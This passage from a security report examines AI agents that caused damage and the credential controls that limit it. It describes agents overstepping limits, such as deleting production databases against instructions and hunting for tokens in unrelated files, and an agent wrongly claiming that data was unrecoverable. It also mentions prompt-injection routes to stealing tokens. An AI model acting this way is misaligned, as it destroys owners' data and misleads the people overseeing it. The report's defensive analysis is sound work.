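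    return schedule_deletion(volume, delay_hours=48)
```

`ask_owner` sends a message to the owner's phone. It schedules the deletion, with the same delay, only if the owner agrees. A token for changing domains would fail the second check even if it were valid in production.

#### Backups outside the agent's reach

Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". These backups help if a bad update damages a table, but not if someone deletes the whole volume.

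An independent backup should be in a separate account, and the agent's machine should hold no credential for that account. The program that makes the backups needs permission to add new copies but not to delete or overwrite old ones. With a nightly backup, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings and could have started restoring the rest immediately. Instead, it waited about two days for its data, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). A company should also practise restoring its backups, since that is the only way to find out whether they work and how long a restore takes.

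### Deletions at Replit and in a Supabase project

In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr. Lemkin had told it to make no changes. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists the Replit failure among incidents with no adversary. Replit had given the agent access to the production database, so it didn't have to search for a token. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones.

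Replit's agent told Lemkin the data was unrecoverable, but a rollback restored it. At PocketOS, the dashboard made the backups look unavailable. So after a deletion, it makes sense to stop the agent and ask the hosting company what it can recover before rebuilding anything by hand.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a third deletion, on 28 July 2026. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live Supabase database of a personal project and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), explains that the agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma can rebuild one of them in a "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent told Prisma to use the production database as the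 shadow.

Prisma reset all 22 tables, then rebuilt the structure from out-of-date files, so two of the tables disappeared. The agent stopped and told the developer what it had done. Backups and other sources supplied most of the content, but the developer still had to rebuild parts of the site.

| Control | PocketOS | Replit | Supabase project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No production credentials within the agent's reach | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
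| Token limited to one kind of operation | Prevents it | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Approval outside the agent | Probably prevents it | Probably prevents it | Depends on the approver |
| 48-hour delay on deleting volumes | Makes it reversible | No effect | No effect |
| Independent, recent backups | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Limit the loss |

The delay has no effect in the last two cases because the agents destroyed data inside a database without deleting its volume. A database role without permission to drop tables, such as the shop's read-only role, would have prevented the Supabase reset. Requiring approval would have been less certain to prevent it because the command, `prisma migrate diff`, sounds as if it only compares things. Antipov recommends requiring confirmation for all of Prisma's migration commands, but the person confirming would still have had to notice which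 database was being used as the shadow.

### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

These accidents are part of a wider pattern. For Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions of production failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. Of the 344 verified cases relevant to businesses that remained, 188 involved an AI system harming an organisation without any outside attacker.

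It isn't possible to work out what share of the 188 cases involved databases or credentials. Halamish and Tokarev sort incidents into three groups:

- 59 cases of poor access control, bypassed safeguards or agents gaining extra privileges
- 22 cases of exposed data or secrets
- 137 cases of other damage, including 65 deletions

These add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and the article doesn't explain the difference. Even if all 65 deletions were among the 188 cases, they would make up only about 35% of them. The deletions also include files, code and cloud resources as well as databases. The exposed-data group also mixes leaked passwords with customer records. Some of the other cases, such as robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, have little to do with database agents.

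The collection also contains at least one mistake. It says that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway had reported a full recovery about a month earlier.

The number of cases can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times agents ran without causing damage. The 188 cases would mean a rate of about one in 5,300 if they came from a million runs, but about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Reported cases are also not a random sample, because a deleted production database makes news, while a company may quietly fix an excessive permission. Halamish and Tokarev think that many leaks and access-control failures never become public.

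For the same reason, the trend is hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They plausibly link this rise to the spread of coding agents. If people were using agents much more, incidents could have risen even while agents became safer per task. People may also have become more likely to report incidents once such stories attracted attention.

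The survey by the research firm EMA reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) has a known number of respondents, but it doesn't provide a rate for incidents like PocketOS's either. Its 65% figure counts companies, not agent runs, and an agent can act out of scope without causing damage.

### Whether to blame the agent or the permissions

There are good reasons to fault the agent. Its task didn't require deleting anything. When it had a problem with a credential, it searched unrelated files for another one instead of asking. It then deleted a volume without checking which environment used it.

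Crane adds that the agent broke explicit safety rules and admitted it in writing. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive git commands, which change a project's code history, unless the user requested them. Deleting a database volume clearly goes against the purpose of that rule, but the wording didn't cover it. The model also wrote the admission afterwards, when Crane asked for an explanation, and a model can give plausible reasons for an action whether or not those reasons led to it.

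The argument for blaming the permissions is that Railway would also have deleted the volume if a faulty script had sent the request. A token that looked harmless could destroy the company's production data with a single request. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, but PocketOS had also left the token in a readable file and had no recent backup that it could restore on its own.

This argument explains why the damage was so large, but the agent's behaviour also mattered. An ordinary script wouldn't have searched unrelated files for a token. A token with too much authority may do no harm in a forgotten file for years while only people and fixed scripts use the machine, then become dangerous once an agent starts looking for ways to finish a task.

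Better models should make such mistakes rarer, but Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one at PocketOS, also wiped a database. PocketOS couldn't retrain Claude, but it could have moved the token and kept its own backups, and Railway changed its API within days. Permissions are therefore the better place to start. The shop should still tell its coding agents to stop and ask when a credential fails, which will prevent some accidents.

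## Credential proxies and short-lived tokens: keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

PocketOS's coding agent could use the Railway token because it could read the file that contained it. Encrypting the file might not have helped, because an agent that can run commands can often run the program that decrypts it. It is safer to keep the usable secret where the agent can't reach it.

### How secrets get into a model's context

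Suppose the shop gives its support agent a shell and puts the Zendesk token in an environment variable. A lookup fails, and the model lists all the variables to find out why. The list, including the token, goes back to the model as text. Applications usually resend the conversation with each model call, so the token goes to the model's provider every time and stays in any log of the session. The model might also copy the token into a reply or a line of code.

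Something like this seems to have happened in a case reported in November. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's variables and exposed live passwords. One news story about an agent's confession is weak evidence, but other people could count what was exposed in another leak that month.

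Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands. If a developer chose not to be asked again, it saved the approved command, often word for word, in a settings file in the project's folder. Some commands contained passwords, and developers published the file on GitHub along with their code. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) credits the security company Apiiro with the discovery.

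Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in these files. InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says Apiiro examined about 104,000 copies, so around 1% contained a secret. GitGuardian, which makes software for finding leaked secrets, found 31,088 in 23,276 repositories, and 5,343 of the secrets still worked at the time. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved the full command in a project file by default.

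Anthropic's documentation advised developers not to publish the file, but nothing in the repository excluded it automatically. Users had reported the problem in August 2025. According to InternetUA, the head of Claude Code's development said the team was considering a built-in secret scanner and changes to permissions. Deleting the file isn't enough because git keeps old versions, so the owner has to replace every secret it contained.

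An agent may send a secret to its model provider even if it never publishes it. The developer Roleke planted realistic fake secrets in six projects and recorded what Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sent to their providers. When Roleke asked for help setting up a project, every agent sent at least one secret in every run. The test was small, and sending a password to a model provider is much less serious than publishing it. But the password is then in another company's systems, and Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* notes that transcripts of its hosted sessions are kept until the customer deletes them.

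Setup guides can also lead to leaked secrets. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for MCP servers, 2,117 of them valid, and partly blames guides that tell developers to paste their keys into these files.

### A credential proxy for the support agent

A credential proxy is a service outside the agent that holds a secret and adds it to approved requests, so that the agent never sees it. If the shop used one for its Zendesk token, a reply to Maria would go as follows:

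1. The shop's code starts the run and gives the agent a random run key, which works only at the proxy and only until the run ends.
2. The agent sends its reply to the proxy with the run key and no Zendesk token.
3. The proxy uses the run key to identify the run and the ticket that started it.
4. It checks that this run may send this type of request to this address.
5. It adds the token and sends the request to Zendesk.
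6. It tells the agent whether the reply went through.

The central part of the proxy could be:

```python
import requests

HOST = "exampleshop.zendesk.com"

def forward(run_key, method, host, path, comment):
    run = active_runs.get(run_key)
    if run is None:
        raise PermissionError("Unknown or finished run")

    allowed = ("PUT", HOST, f"/api/v2/tickets/{run.ticket_id}.json")
    if (method, host, path) != allowed:
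        raise PermissionError("Request not allowed")

    response = requests.put(
        f"https://{HOST}{path}",
        headers={"Authorization": f"Bearer {current_token()}"},
        json={"ticket": {"comment": {"body": comment, "public": True}}},
        allow_redirects=False,
        timeout=10,
    )
    return {"sent": response.status_code == 200}
```

The shop would write `active_runs` and `current_token` itself. Zendesk uses the same address for adding a reply and for changing a ticket's status or owner, so checking the address isn't enough. The proxy therefore builds the request body and takes only the comment's text from the agent. It doesn't follow redirects, because a redirect could lead to an address it hasn't checked.

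The last line deals with secrets in the response. Returning only the fields the agent needs, here a yes or no, is safer than having the proxy search each response for the token and delete it. A search might miss an encoded copy of the token, and it wouldn't recognise other secrets.

The proxy should run on a separate machine, or at least under a user account whose files and memory the agent can't read. If it accepts connections only from the agent's machine, a stranger who gets hold of the run key can't do much with it.

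### Anthropic's and OpenAI's proxies

Anthropic has used this design for git since October 2025. *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the web version of Claude Code runs in a sandbox that never contains the user's GitHub token. Inside the sandbox, git logs in to a proxy with a custom, limited credential. The proxy checks the git operation before attaching the real token. For instance, it checks that git is pushing only to the session's configured branch, since the token itself may allow much more.

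According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company's hosted agents originally ran the code Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials. An attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment to steal the tokens and use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered limiting what the tokens could do, but decided this depended too much on guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token. Instead, it moved the credentials to a vault outside the sandbox where the code runs. When Claude calls an MCP tool, a proxy fetches the right credential from the vault and makes the call.

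Storing a token in a vault prevents an attacker who controls the agent from reading it, but the attacker can still ask the proxy to use it. Narrow token permissions therefore matter as much as they would without the vault.

#### Placeholders

Many command-line programs read a key from an environment variable. For these, Anthropic puts a meaningless placeholder in the variable. The program sends the placeholder in its request, and a proxy replaces it with the real secret as the request leaves the sandbox, provided the destination is on the credential's list of allowed hosts.

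By default, Anthropic's proxy replaces the placeholder in both the headers and the body of a request. Anthropic recommends replacing it only in the headers, because agents often build the body from the material they are working on. If an agent wrote the placeholder into a comment, for example, the proxy would put the real key there, and anyone who could read the comment could see the key.

OpenAI offers placeholders too, with some differences:

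| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts that can receive the secret | A list, or any host if the developer allows it | A list of exact host names, over HTTPS only |
| Where the placeholder goes | Headers, body or both | Headers |
| Effect of replacing a secret | Reaches running sessions | Reaches new sessions only |
| Sandboxes that customers host | Customer builds the proxy | No placeholders |

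Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault doesn't stop running sessions or revoke the token at the service that issued it. After a leak, a company that uses the vault therefore has to cancel those sessions as well as replace the secret.

Docker provides a version for developers' own machines. The secret can stay in a password manager or in AWS Secrets Manager until the proxy needs it, and the sandbox again receives only a placeholder.

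Placeholders don't work if a program calculates something from the secret instead of sending it. Amazon's cloud services, for example, require the client to sign each request with its secret key, and a signature made with the placeholder is invalid. OpenAI advises developers to keep such a key in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the operation.

Anthropic's proxy also doesn't filter responses. If a program in the sandbox exchanges the stored secret for a session token, the token is returned to the sandbox, where the agent can read it. Anthropic recommends doing the exchange outside the sandbox and storing the session token in the vault.

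#### Encrypted traffic

According to Anthropic, an ordinary proxy can't add a token to an HTTPS request because the traffic passing through it is encrypted. The company running the agent has to use a proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, and make the agent's machine trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs also ignore proxy settings, as Node.js's built-in `fetch` does by default.

The support agent avoids this because `post_reply` is a custom tool. The agent gives its text to the shop's proxy, which makes its own encrypted connection to Zendesk. A coding agent that uses dozens of programs is more likely to need the decrypting proxy.

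### Short-lived and narrow tokens

A proxy makes theft harder, but tokens still leak through bugs and logs. OAuth, the standard behind Zendesk's newer tokens, has several ways to make a stolen token less useful.

#### Access and refresh tokens

An OAuth client sends an access token with every request to the service. It sends its refresh token only to the authorization server, which issues a new access token when the old one expires. A Zendesk access token found in yesterday's log has normally expired.

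A thief with the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, so the shop should keep the refresh token in the proxy and never in the agent's environment. Many authorization servers also issue a new refresh token each time one is used and retire the old one. If somebody then tries the old one, the server can treat this as a sign of theft and cancel the whole grant.

#### Audience, key and delegation

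Suppose Maria has logged in to the shop's website and asks the chat agent about her kettle. The shop's login service could issue an access token with this content:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example/mcp",
  "sub": "C4182",
  "act": {"sub": "support-agent"},
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "cnf": {"jkt": "<fingerprint of a public key>"}
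}
```

`iss` identifies the login service, and `exp` is the expiry time, here noon UTC on 5 December 2026. `aud` is the audience, the one service that should accept the token. If the token leaks to a courier company's server, nobody there can use it at the shop's payment service, as long as the payment service checks `aud`.

The `cnf` claim ties the token to a key. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client uses a private key to sign a short statement of each request's HTTP method, address and time. The service checks this signature against the key fingerprint in the token. Somebody who finds only the token in a log can't produce the signature. The private key should be in the proxy, because an attacker who can copy both the key and the token from the agent's environment can use them together.

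The `sub` field identifies Maria as the user, and the `act` field identifies the support agent acting for her. The order service can allow only what both may do, and its log shows that the agent looked up the order on Maria's behalf. If the agent used Maria's own token, the log would suggest that she had looked it up herself. The `act` field comes from RFC 8693, an OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another.

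The ticket agent runs without a login from Maria, so its token should name the agent alone.

### The MCP authorization rules

MCP servers often sit between an agent and another service, so the protocol has rules about which tokens they may accept and send. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) belongs to the version of 28 July 2026. Its main requirements are:

- A client must state which server it wants a token for.
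- A server must check that a token was issued for that server, and reject any other.
- A server must not pass a client's token on to another service. It needs a separate token for that.
- Clients must use PKCE, which makes an intercepted login code useless to anyone but the program that started the login.

Short-lived access tokens are only recommended, but authorization servers must rotate refresh tokens for public clients, which are programs that can't keep their own credentials secret, such as an app on a user's laptop.

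The ban on passing tokens through is the rule developers are most likely to find inconvenient. Suppose the shop's order server needs a delivery date from a courier. Forwarding the token it received from the chat agent would be easy, but the courier would then have to accept tokens that the shop issued for a different purpose, and its log might attribute the request to the chat agent instead of the order server. A thief who stole a token from either service could also use it at the other. Model Context Protocol adds that clients could use such tokens to contact the courier directly and avoid the order server's checks, such as its rate limits.

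Glama's *ADR-005* records how one open-source project removed token passthrough from its MCP server, which gives agents access to the file-storage system Nextcloud. By default, the server now requires tokens that list both itself and Nextcloud as audiences, but it can instead exchange each incoming token for a separate Nextcloud token. The exchange fits the July rules better, because forwarding a two-audience token seems to break the rule that the second service gets a separate token. A stolen two-audience token would also work at both services.

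The July version also requires a client to use its own credentials only with the authorization server that issued them, and to register again if the authorization server changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Otherwise, a malicious MCP server could direct a client to an attacker's login service and collect the credentials there. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that, for a similar reason, clients must now check who issued a login response when the response includes that information.

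These rules don't cover every MCP server. A Model Context Protocol draft that preceded the July version made authorization optional and called for local servers, which run on the user's machine, to take their credentials from the environment. A coding agent with a shell on that machine may be able to read the same environment.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, thieves used OAuth tokens stored for Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. They did not need to manipulate the agent. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the tokens, which gave access to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records.

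According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the company said intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained in its September update how the intruders entered either system or why the tokens were in the AWS environment.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for more credentials, such as AWS keys and passwords. They also used Drift's email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Google told The Hacker News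 (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

Salesforce itself had no flaw for the thieves to exploit. It received valid tokens from an application that its customers had approved.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of its own case. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days counting records and studying how the support system worked. On 17 August, the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare searched the same text and found 104 of its API tokens, which customers had pasted into support requests. It replaced all of them and found no sign of misuse. Nobody told Cloudflare about the theft until 23 August, three days after the revocation.

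#### Which measures would have helped

Short-lived access tokens would probably have made little difference, because the thieves had also taken refresh tokens and the export took only three minutes. Restricting the tokens' audience wouldn't have helped either, because the thieves used the tokens at the service that had issued them.

Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage. A website chatbot may need to create a support case or look up a customer, but it seldom needs to export all of a company's cases. Cloudflare now recommends giving outside applications the least access they need and watching for unusually large exports.

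A restriction on network addresses stopped the thieves at Okta, which sells login software. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that somebody tried a stolen Drift token on the company's Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from approved addresses. Okta calls this the most important control in its case. Its *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits the same set of controls with protecting the company when attackers compromised another supplier that November. The restriction is easy to apply if the supplier uses fixed addresses, but it might have failed if the thieves had sent their requests from inside Drift's cloud environment.

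Bradbury, Okta's security chief, told CyberScoop that DPoP could have prevented the attack. That depends on where Salesloft would have kept the private keys. If the keys had been stored with the tokens, the thieves could have taken both. If the keys had stayed inside a key-management service, the thieves could have requested signatures only while they still had access to Drift's systems.

Like Cloudflare's support cases, which contained 104 tokens, the shop's tickets may contain secrets. Customers paste passwords into tickets without being asked, and a proxy that protects the shop's own token doesn't protect those passwords. The shop could scan incoming tickets for text that looks like a key or password and remove it before the help desk stores the ticket or the model reads it.

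### Limits of credential proxies

A proxy hides the secret from the agent but still carries out any request its rules permit, including sending an insulting reply. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the proxy's allowlist. A proxy that lets a coding agent post to GitHub may therefore let it publish private code there, even if the agent never sees a token.

How much a proxy's rules can restrict an agent depends on the service. Railway's API uses GraphQL, so nearly every operation goes to the same address with the same method. A proxy that checked only the address and method would have let PocketOS's agent delete the company's database. To stop the deletion, the proxy would have had to read the request body and permit only certain operations, such as changing a domain.

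The proxy also becomes a valuable target, because it may hold the keys for every agent a company runs. Drift's token store had this problem on a larger scale, and one break-in exposed hundreds of companies. The shop should keep its proxy small, run no model and no code from the agent on it, and send its logs to a machine the proxy can't alter. The logs must leave out the `Authorization` header, or they will contain the secrets too. A company with many agents may want several proxies, so that a break-in at one doesn't expose every key.

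Many services still offer only long-lived keys, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's vaults accept them. A proxy is most useful for these keys, since a copied one might work for years. The shop should create a separate key for each agent, so it can cancel one without stopping the others, and restrict the key to the proxy's network address if the service allows this. It should also replace these keys regularly, even without signs of a leak. After the theft, Cloudflare started replacing the secrets for its Salesforce integrations every week, a schedule that is practical only with automation.

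## Which controls standards, laws and product defaults now expect

Most of the failures so far had a known repair, such as a restricted database role for the AWS Labs server or a staging-only token for PocketOS. It is a separate question whether anyone expects a company to have such a control before something goes wrong. Four kinds of evidence help to answer it:

- A law or contract requires the control.
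- Official or widely used guidance recommends it.
- Major products have it switched on by default.
- Scans or surveys find it in systems that people have built or deployed.

These often disagree. Agencies can recommend a control years before companies adopt it, and a popular product can make a weak control common.

### Laws and contracts

Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a security vendor's guide, lists several rules that affect agents or their credentials, including the EU AI Act, the payment-card standard PCI DSS and the audit standard SOC 2. These rules mostly set general duties that apply to agents because agents are software. None requires a company to sign its webhooks or give an agent a read-only role.

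PCI DSS comes closest to the controls in the earlier cases. Companies that store or process card numbers have to follow it under their contracts with banks and card networks, although it isn't a law. The last of version 4's delayed requirements became mandatory on 31 March 2025.

If the shop keeps card numbers in the same table as its orders, PCI DSS limits each application account to the privileges it needs. Only the responsible administrators may query stored card data directly, and everyone else must go through a program that restricts what each role can do. A tool that runs any SQL an employee's agent writes would be hard to reconcile with this rule, while a fixed query fits it easily.

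PCI DSS also requires developers to protect custom software against injection attacks, and parameterised queries are the usual way to do this in SQL. It requires strong cryptography for stored passwords and other authentication factors, and it bans hard-coded passwords in scripts and configuration files for application accounts that a person could log in with. A shop that leaves card payments entirely to an outside provider has far fewer of these duties.

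Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has covered orders from any customers the shop has in the EU. It requires security appropriate to the risk, such as encryption, and default settings that limit processing to the personal data each purpose needs. The second requirement makes it hard to justify an agent that can read every customer's orders to answer Maria's question. But the GDPR lets the company choose the method and doesn't mention row-level security. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is more explicit, and since January 2025 has required EU financial firms to limit access to what approved activities need.

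The EU Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and connected devices that companies put on the EU market. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to ship products with a secure default configuration, control access to them and protect stored data, for instance by encrypting it. The requirement for secure defaults could affect an MCP server that ships with every tool enabled. The Act generally won't apply to software that volunteers publish without a commercial purpose, or to an agent that the shop builds only for itself.

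One part of the Act has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This probably wouldn't have shortened n8n's seven-week delay in announcing its form flaw, because the duty starts only when the manufacturer knows of attacks.

The EU AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. Providers must design these systems to resist outside manipulation and to let people oversee and stop them. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses like hiring until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company with such an agent should check which date is in force. An agent that looks up kettle orders is unlikely to count as high-risk.

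SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates are voluntary, though business customers often require them by contract. The *OWASP MCP Security Guide* from Bastion, a company that helps others prepare for these audits, describes OWASP's advice on MCP servers as a good match for both, but notes that OWASP doesn't make this connection itself. An auditor may therefore ask the shop about access control without asking about its agent.

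### The cyber agencies' guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is the most detailed official guidance. It comes from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. It is not legally binding and, according to its disclaimer, the material is general.

The agencies want companies to limit an agent's permissions to the exact resources, operations and times it needs. One of their examples of excessive access is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In effect, they are asking for row-level limits, although they don't use the term.

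The guidance recommends validating everything an agent receives, filtering for prompt injection and having the agent consider how far it can trust each source. It describes these input controls as a partial mitigation. It also recommends integrity and freshness checks for messages, which an HMAC signature and a timestamp provide for a webhook. The guidance never mentions webhooks or parameterised queries, so programmers have to work out how the general advice applies to them.

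The agencies advise giving each agent its own identity and keys, and replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent left to decide may not request it when it is needed.

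One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the shop. An agent sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The company has added an outside scheduling component with broad access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over that component can use account functions that should require a new permission check, and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The shop's credential proxy avoids this by checking every request against the ticket that started the run.

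Some of the other recommendations are less convincing. The agencies suggest having several agents check one another's work, but a hostile ticket may mislead all of them if they all read it. The guidance also makes dozens of recommendations but gives little indication of which to implement first.

Its broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this for individuals on 11 August, in a notice about an incident with an agent. The shop could reasonably call order look-ups low-risk if its code restricts each one to a single customer, but refunds would be harder to describe that way.

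### NSA and NIST

The US National Security Agency, one of the six, published separate guidance on MCP in May. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the agency observes that many MCP servers have no authentication, and that those that have it often fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to change or delete. It also criticises the protocol for making authorization optional and for not requiring servers to manage how tokens expire and get replaced.

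The NSA describes how a harmless server can become dangerous without anyone making an obvious mistake. A developer might deploy a weather tool without restrictions because it reads only public data. If someone later reuses it to look up people or equipment at the same location, those restrictions become necessary.

NIST, the US standards institute, is at an earlier stage. In August 2025, it proposed control overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. One proposed overlay is for single-agent systems and another is for multi-agent systems. In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST asks how companies should identify agents, authorise them and record whom they act for. According to Cycode, NIST's broader AI Agent Standards Initiative began the same month.

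Neither concept paper sets requirements. The overlays could carry more weight later, because US federal agencies already have to use the underlying catalogue.

### OWASP's lists and the MCP rules

Auditors and vendors widely use OWASP's lists, although OWASP cannot enforce its guidance. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entries. The first is hostile content that changes an agent's goals, as in the Supabase demonstration. The second is misuse of legitimate tools, and the third includes agents that reuse or leak inherited credentials.

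*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a summary by the security vendor Akto, recommends addressing tool misuse by checking a tool's arguments and enforcing authorization "independently of the agent's reasoning". It also recommends additional approval for destructive actions.

OWASP also has a Top 10 for MCP, which is still in beta. Leaked secrets and long-lived tokens come first, followed by permissions that expand over time. For companies that use other people's servers, OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) emphasises least privilege and human oversight.

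For people who build servers, OWASP published a guide in February 2026, according to Stacklok's *The MCP Security Checklist*. FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist* presents the guide's "Minimum Bar" as 15 checks to complete before production. FlowHunt sells security audits based on this list, so the explanations and tests it adds may not all be OWASP's own. Several of the checks concern the eight controls compared below:

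- A query in one user's session can't return another user's data.
- Inputs and outputs are treated as untrusted and have size limits.
- Access tokens last minutes, and the server validates them on every call.
- Secrets stay in a vault, and the model never sees them.

FlowHunt allows a server either to reject SQL injection attempts or to escape the dangerous characters, though parameterised queries are safer than both.

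The Model Context Protocol security guidance distinguishes requirements from recommendations. For example, an application that installs local servers with one click must first show the user the entire command it will run. The guidance only recommends running that server in a sandbox, although a sandbox would protect users who approve the command without reading it.

"Must" here means that software has to follow the rule to conform to the protocol, but there is no fine for breaking it. Some rules also depend on other companies. Clients must name the server they want a token for, but according to the Model Context Protocol, this ties the token to that server only if the authorization server supports it.

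The guidance documents also differ on how long a short-lived token should last. The cyber agencies say it should expire when the job ends, and FlowHunt says it should expire within minutes. The MCP rules recommend a short life without giving a number. Zendesk's default of 30 minutes probably meets FlowHunt's standard, but a run that answers one ticket in 20 seconds leaves a token that works for about 29 more minutes. The shop's own proxy issues a run key that expires when the run ends.

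### Defaults in major products

Defaults matter because many people never change them. Those of the products in the earlier sections vary widely:

| Product | Limited by default | Left open by default |
|---|---|---|
| Supabase's MCP server | New tables in new projects need explicit grants | Writing, and access to every project |
| Microsoft's SQL MCP Server | No model-written SQL | All seven tools on, including deletion |
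| Google's MCP Toolbox, custom tools | Prepared statements | No allowed values for table names |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | The agent can't write directly | Comments can carry private text the agent may read |
| OpenClaw | Labels on most outside text | Commands run without approval |
| n8n 3.0 | Encrypted credentials; Slack events need a signing secret | No way to rotate the instance key |
| Railway | 48 hours to undo a volume deletion | Account tokens work in every environment |
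| Zendesk | OAuth tokens last 30 minutes | Full access if the developer sets no scope |

Several of the limits, including Railway's delay on API deletions and Supabase's new grants, followed public failures. Companies can evidently change a default quickly once they decide to.

The protections in Microsoft's server are uneven. Its tools can't alter the structure of a database, so an agent couldn't use them to drop a table, as an agent did in the Supabase project. But it can delete every row if its role permits it. Configuration values such as the database connection can come from a key vault, an environment variable or plain text in the file, so the developer is responsible for choosing a safe option.

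New protocol rules also take time to reach products. In April 2026, Microsoft's server used the June 2025 version of MCP as a fixed default. It doesn't get the protections in the July 2026 version until Microsoft updates it.

The trend is partly toward fewer approvals. The agencies want people to approve high-impact actions, but Anthropic has made a mode with fewer approvals the default on three of its plans. This can be reasonable, because people who click through requests without reading them may create only "the illusion of oversight", as the Frontier Model Forum warns. Asking only before actions that are hard to undo probably protects more than asking before every command.

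### Surveys and scans of MCP servers

Most figures on how people run MCP servers come from companies that sell security products, and other vendors often repeat them without explaining the method. In 2025, the security company Astrix analysed more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers. According to the software company Unicrew, 88% of them needed a credential, and 53% relied on long-lived secrets such as API keys.

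Long-lived keys were very common, but it isn't clear whether the 53% is a share of all the servers, which would mean about 2,800 used such keys, or only of those that needed a credential, which would mean about 2,400.

Stacklok reports that only 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth as of early 2026, and that the rest use static keys, shared tokens or no authentication. Astrix published the same 8.5% figure in 2025, so Stacklok's number probably comes from that survey and can't show whether practice has improved since. Some of the servers without OAuth may not need authentication. About 12% of Astrix's sample worked without a credential, and a calculator that runs on a developer's own laptop has little reason to require a login.

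Astrix also counted published projects, so an abandoned hobby server had as much weight as one that thousands of companies use. And the key a server uses to reach another service doesn't show whether the server checks who is calling it. For example, the shop's order server could have a secure login for its customers and still connect to the database with a ten-year-old password.

In July 2025, the security company Knostic searched the internet for running MCP servers and found 1,862. Its researchers checked 119 by hand, and every one listed its tools without requiring a login. If those 119 were a random sample, at least about 97% of the 1,862 would have done the same. But the search may have missed servers that reveal nothing to strangers, so the true share could be lower. Seeing a list of tools is also less serious than being able to run them.

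Unicrew also cites Practical DevSecOps, a training company, which counted more than 30 CVEs in MCP software in January and February 2026. In 43% of them, the software passed input directly to a command shell, which is the same basic mistake as pasting a customer's text into SQL. The count depends heavily on how many researchers were looking, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

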